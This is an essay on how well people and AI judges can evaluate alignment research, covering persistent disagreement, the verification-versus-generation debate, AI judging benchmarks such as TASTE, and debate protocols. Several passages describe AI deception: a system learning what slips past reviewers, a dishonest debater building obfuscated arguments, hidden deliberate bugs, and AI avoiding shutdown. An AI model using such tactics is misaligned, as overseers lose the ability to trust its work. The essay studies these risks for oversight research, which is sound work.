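Ben's reading is defensible. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gave the example of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Professional investors judged it an extremely good investment until it became the worst they had ever made. The commenter thought that betting on selection against deceptive AI would always be like this, because all the evidence could look good until a dramatic failure. But almost nothing anyone can do today would change Ben's mind, which is a weakness of his reading. Ann can reasonably expect him to explain why the stronger model will be different in kind.

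### When more evidence doesn't help

People can keep disagreeing no matter how much evidence they share. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed this in work that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains. People will eventually agree if they are certain about the process that produces their observations and those observations can in principle reveal the truth. But even an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty about this process can prevent them from ever agreeing.

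A made-up safety test, which aligned models usually pass and misaligned ones usually fail, shows the mechanism. Ann is certain that the test is right 70% of the time, and Ben is certain that it is right 90% of the time. Both start with even odds that a particular model is aligned, and the model then passes 70 of 100 runs. Each pass multiplies Ann's odds by 7/3 and each failure divides them by 7/3, so 40 more passes than failures make her almost certain that the model is aligned. Ben's factor is 9, so he becomes even more certain, although he and Ann still disagree about how accurate the test is.

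They might instead have some doubt about the test. Each is 99% sure that its accuracy is within a percentage point of what they expected, and spreads the other 1% of their probability evenly from 0 to 100%. They do this separately for aligned and misaligned models. After a very large number of tests, the pass rate settles at 70%.

The 70% pass rate is what Ann expected from an aligned model, and she expected about 30% from a misaligned one, so she becomes more than 99.9% sure that the model is aligned. Ben expected either 90% or 10%. The result fits neither and surprises him equally whether the model is aligned or misaligned, so he concludes that he was wrong about the test and stays 50% sure that the model is aligned. More runs would only measure the pass rate more precisely.

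In general, a person's final odds that the model is aligned are

prior odds × g(ρ) / h(ρ),

where ρ is the long-run pass rate, g(ρ) is how likely the person thought that rate would be for an aligned model, and h(ρ) is the same for a misaligned one. The ratio is about 5,000 for Ann and exactly 1 for Ben. In the example from Acemoglu and colleagues, the two people end up with different beliefs whatever they observe.

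This shows only that lasting disagreement is possible. Ann and Ben would have converged if they had expected the same accuracy from the test, and they could agree on its accuracy by running it on models they already know to be aligned or misaligned. Researchers can partly do this now by deliberately training flaws into models. But the long-running disagreements are about models more capable than any yet built, and nobody has a correctly labelled collection of those.

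### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions), put it at 0.12%.

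In odds, that is 1 to 4 against about 1 to 830, which differ by a factor of about 200. Five pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, would combine to a factor at least that large, if both groups agreed on the ratios.

The participants exchanged arguments for weeks, and neither group moved substantially towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20.

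The groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or very low wellbeing. A good part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take.

There were only 22 participants, picked because they disagreed, and they were arguing about the level of risk rather than research directions. But the result is what we would expect from Cara's case. The participants had plenty of time to correct misunderstandings, yet the gap between them remained, and there were still few near-term observations that both sides would interpret in the same way.

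### Arguing about who was right before

Researchers can also try to settle a dispute by waiting to see whose predictions come true, but this works badly when the positions weren't precise enough to score. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recalls that in about 2018 he rejected a scenario in which an AI system improves itself to a decisive lead within days or months, before anyone has built anything remotely comparable. People who had seemed to be describing this scenario now tell him that they never predicted it and had only declined to rule it out. Shah allows that this may be true. But he is sure that he would have made bad predictions if he had deferred to his own understanding of what MIRI and Yudkowsky had written, even though he had spent a lot of time reading it.

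A participant in the discussion of Leike's 2022 post made a similar complaint. Yudkowsky had once written that getting an AI to understand human language was a very hard problem, and by 2022 this didn't look so hard. The participant still agreed with him that it may be very hard to get an AI to report what it is really thinking. Being wrong about the first problem is some evidence against his judgement of the second, but how much depends on how similar the problems are, which people also disagree about.

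Opponents also misdescribe each other. Yudkowsky argues that people will get only one chance to align superintelligence. Some critics took him to mean that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing useful about alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that his opponents were forced to misinterpret him because the idea was so devastating to their position. Shah disagrees with both. He thinks Yudkowsky obviously values experiments, and that most of the people Yudkowsky was accusing obviously understand the idea of having one chance. He thinks they really disagree about whether the trial and error possible on the present path is enough, or whether having only one chance makes catastrophe very likely by itself. Much of the argument was closer to misreading, but the disagreement Shah describes is a difference in empirical expectations, the largest category in the table.

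Personal experience makes this worse. Shah compared two posts that criticised opposite camps in AI safety and judged them about equally wrong, although his first impression was that one was much closer to the truth. He attributed that impression to constantly running into the behaviour one post complained about and hardly ever seeing what the other described, though he expects it exists. People can't easily convey years of such experience in an argument.

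### Wentworth's diagnosis

In a 2024 post, Wentworth attributes most of his disagreements with Christiano to their different beliefs about verification. He compares each person's worldview to a computer program. Two programs that are identical except for one number may still give different outputs almost everywhere, and he calls that one difference a delta.

Wentworth traces several apparently unrelated disagreements with Christiano to a difference over how easy verification is. He reasons that if buyers can't see what is wrong with products, most household goods will have hidden faults worth fixing. By the same logic, large organisations will be deeply dysfunctional because they depend on delegation. Software will be full of missed improvements because users can't tell when their tools are bad, so AI systems that become better programmers than people will quickly find huge gains in efficiency.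 Wentworth therefore expects a fairly sudden jump in AI capabilities. On his account, Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, and so trusts delegation more and expects smoother progress.

If this were right, people could learn something about AI by studying how well verification works in ordinary life. One reader suggested doing so. The reply was that the idea is testable but that testing it would take a lot of work, because it implies weak claims about many things and somebody would have to investigate each one closely.

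Christiano didn't answer. According to a reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he had stopped taking part in public discussion when he went to work for the US government, so his published writing was well out of date. Others answered for him, including Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy or that delegation is fundamentally viable. As an example, Xu said that Christiano is good at hiring because he knows how hard it is to tell whether somebody is good at a job.

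Another commenter, who said they shared Christiano's position, thought Wentworth had answered the wrong claim. They believed that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. Hidden faults in a fridge would count against this claim only if building a better fridge from scratch were easier than noticing the faults. They also rejected the chain of consequences, saying for instance that their opinion of large organisations came from observing that these often do better than small ones.

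This commenter's case for handing alignment research to AI starts from assumptions about AI progress rather than from verification. The commenter assumes that progress will continue whatever safety researchers do, and that it will come in moderate steps. At some point, then, there will be AI systems twice as smart as people, and somebody will have to align systems four times as smart. If people have failed to align the first systems, more research by people alone probably won't save them. If they have succeeded, they would do better with those systems' help.

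This is a good argument against refusing AI help on principle, but it leaves out the case that worries most sceptics, in which people don't know whether they have succeeded. The first systems might be sincere but careless, or good at research that people can check and poor at the rest. People would then have to judge the systems' work themselves. The commenter did accept that the difficulty of verification matters when deciding whether to slow AI progress.

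Another objection was that Wentworth moved between claiming that some properties are hard to verify, which is easy to defend, and claiming that most important ones are, which is much harder to defend. Wentworth replied that he needs only one such property, because people can't safely outsource a system's alignment if they can't verify a property they must get right to survive. His candidates were strategic deception, whether the system builds another AI, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" extend to new situations in the same way as ours.

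His critics answered that strategic deception covers many kinds of behaviour, and that people can detect some of them, which gives evidence about how prone a training method is to producing the rest. The critics said people could then stop, or change the method. One participant in the exchange doubted that an AI company would stop. By the end, that participant and the critic roughly agreed that selecting against visible deception was unlikely to be enough. They still disagreed about whether the world would pause if there were clear evidence of deception, and they noticed that this had little to do with verification.

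So Wentworth's delta probably isn't the main thing that divides the two camps. Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once the claims are separated, because verification can be hard and still be easier than generation. The rest is largely about how many undetected failures people can survive and what they would do about the ones they detect. Xu once suggested that one of his own disagreements was really about how anyone knows when they have enough information to know something, which would be even harder to settle with examples like fridges.

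### What disagreement says about difficulty

One reader of Wentworth's post found it funny that so many smart people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers. Another comment called the disagreement strong evidence that questions usually don't have such answers. One could argue similarly that if experts can't agree on which alignment research is good, evaluating it can't be easier than producing it.

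Evaluating alignment research can be hard and still be much easier than producing it. Suppose that 100 experts try to solve an alignment problem and one succeeds. The others then have to choose between the real solution and a convincing wrong one. If about 40% of them can tell which is right and the rest guess, about 70% will choose correctly, and two experts picked at random will agree only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone guessed. Even so, about 40 times as many experts could recognise the solution as could find it.

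Agreement rates can also make judges look worse than they are. If each judge independently picks the better of two proposals with probability a, two judges agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Judges who are right 80% of the time will agree on only 68% of pairs. The safety researchers agreed 53% of the time before their discussions, which is the rate expected from judges who are right 62% of the time. These calculations assume that one proposal in each pair is better and that the judges' mistakes are independent. If the judges share a bias, they will agree more often without being right more often, and the calculation will overstate their accuracy.

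Disagreement is evidence about how reliable evaluation is in absolute terms. When experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong. This is evidence against the strong version of Leike's claim, that unaided people can reliably tell good proposals from bad ones. It has very little bearing on the weak version, that people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at producing them. The experts in the example find judging much easier than solving, but they would still be poor judges of a large set of proposals in which convincing wrong ones far outnumbered right ones.

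To test the weak version, somebody would have to measure how well the same people produce and evaluate solutions to the same problems, and find out later which solutions worked. Evidence against it would be that people in some field regularly produce sound work but can't recognise sound work by others. This could happen because, as one commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* explained, authors can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while reviewers have to assess whatever they are sent. Reviewers could run into work they don't understand much more often with an AI system that works in an unfamiliar way than with a colleague.

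The answer may also depend on the size of what is being judged. A programmer in the same discussion described getting lost when a colleague takes over the next step of a half-finished piece of code. The programmer finds it easy to review a finished feature, and much faster than writing one, but often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the project. At that level, the programmer would rather make the decisions than judge someone else's. After a few months, users' responses show whether the feature was worthwhile, but the direction of the company is then hard to judge in the same way. Alignment researchers seem to be in a similar position. They are still arguing about whether MIRI's proofs mattered, although they could settle disputes about the proofs' correctness in an afternoon.

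### Could anybody adopt a human solution?

Leike points out that if evaluation were hopeless, as some people conclude from all this, somebody who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. Strictly, a developer could still adopt the solution after spending as much effort checking it as its author spent finding it. But Leike's point is a real problem for anyone who argues for relying on human researchers because people can't evaluate AI's work, since people would also struggle to evaluate the human researchers' work.

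Wei Dai replied that he worries people are too easily convinced. If he is right, developers could adopt human solutions all the time even if evaluation were terrible, and some of those solutions would be wrong. People's success in persuading one another would then be no evidence that they can recognise good work. This weakens Leike's argument but doesn't help those who prefer human research, because the worry applies equally to work by humans.

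A different reply does favour human authors. People make honest mistakes, but hardly anyone searches for proposals that look secure and aren't. Reviewers of human work rely on this, usually without thinking about it. Suppose one proposal in five is sound, and reviewers accept all the sound ones but also 10% of the unsound ones, whose mistakes they miss. About 71% of accepted proposals will be sound. Now suppose the unsound proposals come from a system that has learned what gets past these reviewers, so that they accept 80% of them. Only 24% of accepted proposals will be sound, although the reviewers are as skilled as before.

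Another participant in the 2022 discussion suggested trusting authors who had produced many good proposals on other problems, even if nobody could judge their work on alignment. Developers could likewise trust an AI system with a good record. The same participant noted that this approach has the same kind of difficulty, because a good record on problems that people can check may not carry over to ones they can't.

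Human and AI authors differ in degree. Human proposals have also been selected to some extent for looking good, because researchers whose work appeals to reviewers get the jobs and grants. But a researcher gets perhaps a few hundred such judgments in a career, while even InstructGPT went through about 300,000 training episodes.

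## How well AI systems judge alignment research

Leike's plan depends on AI judges doing most of the reading. TASTE, a test that Baig and colleagues built from safety researchers' confident preferences, is the most direct measure so far of how well AI judges would do this. Each of its 92 questions asks which of two proposals a researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

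### Nineteen models and 92 pairs

Fable 5's score of 60% (55 pairs right) isn't clearly better than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's score is also the highest of 19, and the highest score among 19 coin-tossers would average just under 60%.

The other scores also look like random guessing. The lowest is 41%, and all 19 average 52% with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, the spread that chance alone would produce. Baig and colleagues give each score a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the test can't rank these models.

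Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning effort is some further evidence that it has real skill. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test, where it had to score one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both versions.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers depends on which pairs are counted. Claude wrote each proposal in answer to a question, and some pairs contain two answers to the same question.

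| Pairs | Number of pairs | Fable 5 | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 60% | 77% |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | 52 | 62% | about 70% |
| Different questions, model sees the questions | 74 | 69% | 76% |
| Different questions, hidden from the model | 74 | 61% | 76% |
| Same question, model sees it | 18 | 31% | 82% |
| Same question, hidden from the model | 18 | 47% | 82% |

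Fable 5 comes within seven points of the researchers in one row and falls 51 points behind in another. The subsets are small, so neither figure is precise. The four most frequent proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, and leaving those pairs out halves the gap.

Readers of the study on LessWrong thought the comparison was unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals while each model had to answer alone. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other at close to the chance rate, although that was on ordinary pairs of proposals, which are harder than the ones in the test. One team member, replying for Baig and colleagues, accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than two researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader thought neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten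 minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web.

All 19 models came out by July 2026, and there seem to be no public TASTE scores for later ones.

### Which mistakes the models make

The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Judges, including the models, were instructed to focus on the content and told that all the proposals answered their questions well enough. Yet when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three more correct answers per model out of 18.

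The order of the proposals also affected the answers. Models gave a probability that the first proposal was better, and swapping the two changed this by an average of 4 percentage points for Fable 5 and 25 for the most sensitive model. Some of that was inconsistency, since the most sensitive model's answers also moved by 16 points when it got the same question again in the same order. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the effect of a simple preference for the first proposal. Models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score lower, but the scores are noisy, so the link is weak evidence.

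A third problem is that models can apparently identify which proposals researchers would find new, but don't use this when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but barely with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own.

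Examples of researchers' past judgements helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' justifications show that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. That may be a good way to predict that researcher's judgements, but it wouldn't help anyone find better research.

The main version of the test encourages this, because the model has to predict what a specific researcher thought. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Fable 5's stayed at 60%. In both versions, a perfect score requires matching the judgements of the six people who supplied the answers, including any mistaken ones.

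### Experts' ratings of arguments

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) created another benchmark, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, by asking experts to rate arguments instead of proposals. They were interested in questions with no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, as in much of philosophy and some of AI safety. They think it is easier to agree on whether an objection is good than on who is right.

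The dataset had 951 objections to short position texts. Experts rated each objection on, among other things, how central its target was to the position, how strongly it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct. One of the texts is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that her beliefs are never wrong, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

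One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, since the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave nearly full marks to a different objection, that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise.

GPT-5 was the best judge in 2025, with a weighted error of 0.080 in ranking objections to the same text, compared with 0.173 for random answers. Extra reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies mostly train models to reason on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over. Leike's team found something similar on its own fuzzy tasks, but Fable 5's improvement on TASTE suggests this may not be true of every model.

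Models have since improved, and the dataset has grown to 1,461 objections and 2,140 ratings. The dataset now makes up 60% of the index described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Another 20% comes from 567 checks of whether a model's opinions are consistent, such as whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than A. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

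Claude Opus 5 led the index in August 2026 with a score of 73.6 out of 100, plus or minus 2.1 points. The research group Epoch AI explains that the score on the rated arguments is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Because experts disagree somewhat, even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on that part and about 91 on the whole index. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the limit on the rated arguments in about a year.

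Opus 5 leads this index but scored only 51% on the main version of TASTE. Judging arguments may therefore be a different skill from judging proposals, although TASTE is too small to show this.

The index has limitations. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model that matched the ratings perfectly would mostly have learned to judge as she does. She and her colleagues also warned in 2025 that a model could do well by recognising writing styles, because the long objections they wrote were almost always strong and those written by models were disproportionately weak. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Even if a model rated every argument correctly, a developer would still have to decide what the arguments imply together before deploying a system.

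### Citations

Citations are much easier to collect than expert ratings. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. They trained models to pick the more cited paper in each pair using their titles, abstracts and dates.

The best of the specially trained models, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs of papers. GPT-5.4 Thinking got 81.6% without special training. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper after the two swapped places, so an inconsistent model could score far below 50%, and one small model started at 5%. Part of the weakest models' gain from training therefore came from answering more consistently, not from judging papers better.

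The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after those in its training pairs. For pairs of papers from the ICLR conference, it picked the one with the better review scores 88.5% of the time. Training still helped when both papers were linked to the same faculty member or were on closely matched topics, so the model's accuracy didn't depend only on famous names and fashionable subjects.

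The model may still have learned to predict a subtler kind of popularity. Researchers cite work that helps with what they are already doing, so a paper in a crowded area tends to get more citations than one that few people are ready to build on. In alignment, a method that many people try and then abandon can get many citations, including from papers that explain why it failed. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first and that their controls can't remove every bias.

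They then used a citation judge to train another model to propose ideas. For 81.5% of the test papers, a panel of three AI models preferred the trained model's follow-up idea to the untrained model's. Nobody carried out the ideas. This is evidence that training a model with one AI judge can lead other AI judges to prefer its ideas, which would also happen if the judges shared a bias.

### Experimental results

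Experimental results are a more objective target for AI systems to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which did better on most of the benchmarks. They tested 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the predicting model's training data.

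Without special training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, even with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs, it got 77%. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help, probably because the reasoning it learned from was often unsound.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and gave 45 of the pairs to five researchers each. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, a gap of this size could easily be luck. The stronger finding is that researchers who had mostly published on the topic did no better than chance. They spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, so longer study might have helped.

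Researchers agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each researcher's own vote counts towards that majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the researchers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

The system was also tested on 33 pairs, each comparing a standard method with an unpublished prompting idea that researchers had implemented for Si's ideation study. It got 21 right (63.6%), which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

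Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts the system might be using. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference. They also had a model suggest hundreds of features that might sway the system, such as more complex mathematics. Across the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81% when the winning idea had the feature and 69% when it didn't. The system apparently relies partly on such features.

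*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026) finds that small models trained for this task can match or beat leading ones, but it doesn't yet show that they improve the choice of ideas in practice. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 experiments, which had taken over 171,000 hours on high-end chips. Giving a model the lessons of past experiments raised the correlation between its predicted ranking of new experiments and their actual ranking by 0.27. Adding these lessons could help more than switching to a different model or adding reasoning effort. When an automated researcher could try only a fixed number of ideas, the lessons made its best improvement 15.8% larger, or 11.6% larger if they came from other research settings.

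These results are encouraging for research that can be scored, because a laboratory that keeps records of its failures can train an AI judge on those records. The judge can learn to predict which of two defences will do better on a jailbreak benchmark, but the records don't show whether the benchmark measures anything that matters for a more capable system. The records also contain no results for research that nobody can yet test.

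### Do models judge better than they generate?

The claimed asymmetry is between producing and judging the same kind of work. Researchers have measured how well language models do each, and they call the difference the generation–verification gap.

Results in mathematics give some support to the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended problems, and people marked every step as right or wrong. Each model then marked its own steps. On nearly all the problems, the share of steps that a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right.

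Even a poor judge can score higher at judging steps than at producing them. A model that approved all its own steps would judge correctly only the ones it got right, so its accuracy would be the same on both tasks. If it got only 30% of its steps right, marking them right or wrong at random would give it 50% accuracy as a judge. The result shows that the models can find some of their own mistakes, but not that they find enough of them to be trusted.

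*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to judge answers well without getting much better at producing them. The proof applies to models that judge an answer by how much more likely training has made them to write it. Such a model can learn to rank correct answers above wrong ones while its chance of writing a correct one grows by at most a constant factor. If that chance started at one in a billion, the model might still almost never write a correct answer. One of the paper's examples is finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to do even though a proposed route is easy to check.

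Factual questions are different because a bare answer contains nothing to check. A judge who doesn't know the capital of a country can't tell whether someone else's answer is right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap between generating and verifying answers for one model on a set of factual questions, and another in which models generated answers better than they verified them on a different kind of task. It suggests that the first result concerns facts that are very common in training data, and that the gap exists for other facts.

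Judging a research proposal involves following its reasoning, as in mathematics, but it also requires knowing what has been tried and how such methods usually turn out. Nobody seems to have measured the gap between producing and evaluating alignment research by having the same models write and judge proposals and then carrying the proposals out.

The TASTE data hint that, for AI models, research proposals may be harder to evaluate than to write. In 51% of their ratings, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6's proposals at least 3 out of 5, the level of a scholar on a research fellowship. When Opus 4.6 judged the same proposals, it scored 45% at predicting which ones researchers would prefer, no better than chance.

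However, the model had help, because the selection among its drafts favoured those most similar to proposals by experienced researchers. Baig and colleagues thought this improved the quality but reduced the novelty. The same model was therefore useful as a judge when it had good examples for comparison, but a really new idea will have no such examples.

### When AI judges make the same mistakes

A team could try to make up for weak judges by using many of them. How much this helps depends on how far their errors are correlated. If n equally noisy judges score a proposal and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, averaging the scores is as good as averaging

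n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. With c = 0.5, a hundred judges are worth slightly less than two independent ones, and no number of judges is ever worth more than two.

Models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. They do so more often if they come from the same developer, share an architecture, or are both accurate. The link with accuracy may partly be because some wrong answers are nearly right and mislead good models in particular. Even so, a team that picks the most accurate models as judges may get a panel whose errors are less varied.

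Choosing a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper models built to make decisions, using both to mark work against written criteria. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human markers. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high reasoning effort, and so did the companies' more expensive models. The judges may all have read the criteria too literally, missed conventions that the human markers took for granted, or been reluctant to give top marks. The data don't show which explanation is right, and in some cases the human markers may have been wrong.

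TASTE shows how this can affect judgements of safety research. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same visible question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%, and the average was 33%. Models guessing independently would have averaged close to 50%. Models from eight companies made the same kind of mistake, so a majority vote among them would probably have done worse than chance.

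## Helping judges and combining evidence

If all the AI judges on a panel make the same mistake, a majority vote won't correct it. But AI critics can point out flaws for a person to confirm, and the weak version of Leike's claim depends on this kind of help.

### Written critiques

An early experiment made Leike, a co-author, much more optimistic about this kind of help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They then asked people to find as many flaws in summaries as they could, some with eight of the model's critiques and others alone. Those with help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

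To check whether readers with help were accepting bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues had some writers plant a flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases, 73% and 71%, so the extra criticisms were mostly real. Readers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, even though the task isn't hard for people. Leike suspected that they hadn't been very careful.

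A critic can only help with flaws that it states. Suppose a model can tell that 80 out of 100 summaries are flawed but can explain the flaw in only 60. For the other 20, the model has information that its user never gets. Saunders and colleagues call this difference between detecting and stating flaws the discriminator–critique gap. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to criticise. But the gap showed no clear sign of shrinking as models grew. Leike thought the gap was surprisingly small, but worried that it didn't shrink.

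Today's models can criticise whole papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. Pooling critiques works better than pooling votes here, because only one system needs to find an error if a person can then confirm it. However, pooling critiques also pools false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

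All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong numbers because the critic has to know what should have been there. Wentworth had the same worry about asking an AI system whether a paper lacks a key idea.

Many people who receive AI reviews also think the reviews miss things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a pilot at AAAI, a large AI conference, where 49.4% of authors and committee members surveyed agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Respondents still rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria.

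### Debate

Critics can be wrong too, so it helps if the author can answer back. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debates in which a person picks the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example about software:

1. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second system reviews it.
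2. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The author traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right.
4. The reviewer picks one step of the trace and claims that a software library used there doesn't behave as the author says.
5. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version is different.
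6. A person checks the installed version and declares a winner.

The person settles a dispute about thousands of lines of code by checking one small fact. If training rewards the winner, the author should learn to write code that survives such challenges.

The 2018 proposal included a proof that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks can get correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and is probably much larger. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the flaw in a false argument.

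### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trying debate with human debaters and judges around 2020. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the flaw was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that somebody made by multiplying two secret primes. Nobody has publicly factored it. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

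- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which. Someone who could always identify a false claim could keep halving the range and find a factor after about a thousand steps. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain an error somewhere.

Random checks don't help much either. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20, there is a 98% chance that all 20 are correct and the judge can't tell the argument from one with no false steps.

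Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a sensible judge, who could learn that proofs about primality tests are much easier to check than claims about factors. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments. For each question, they could construct flawed arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones. The debaters could have written out every step for a checker, but this is often infeasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short in a form AI can judge may be far too long to produce in a form people can judge.

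The problem especially affects research taste. An expert can be rightly confident in a judgement based on years of examples but unable to give an argument that an outsider could check step by step. The outsider then can't tell the expert's honest but incomplete case from a dishonest one.

### Throwing out what lacks evidence

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike answers that people could learn how primality tests work and accept the result as evidence. The harder case is a model with a reliable intuition that it can't support. If it writes code that depends on some number being prime and gives no evidence for this, an AI assistant can point out the omission and people can throw the code away, whether the model was right or the code contained a deliberate bug.

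This makes the process safer, but people lose good work. Leike accepted that the loss could be substantial, and that people might have to do some tasks themselves even though a model could do them well. He was unsure how often this would happen, but expected that measuring the discriminator–critique gap would reveal the problem if it were widespread.

His rule is easy to apply when evidence is plainly absent. But an obfuscated argument contains plenty of evidence, and every step that anyone checks looks fine. To apply the rule here, the assistant would have to recognise that the argument as a whole is too fragile to trust.

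Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate that does roughly this. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one of those probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

In the RSA example, the estimator no longer has to identify which claim about X is false. It can give both claims probabilities too low to support the conclusion. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, which it can't do without more information about where the factors are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with a comparable amount of computation.

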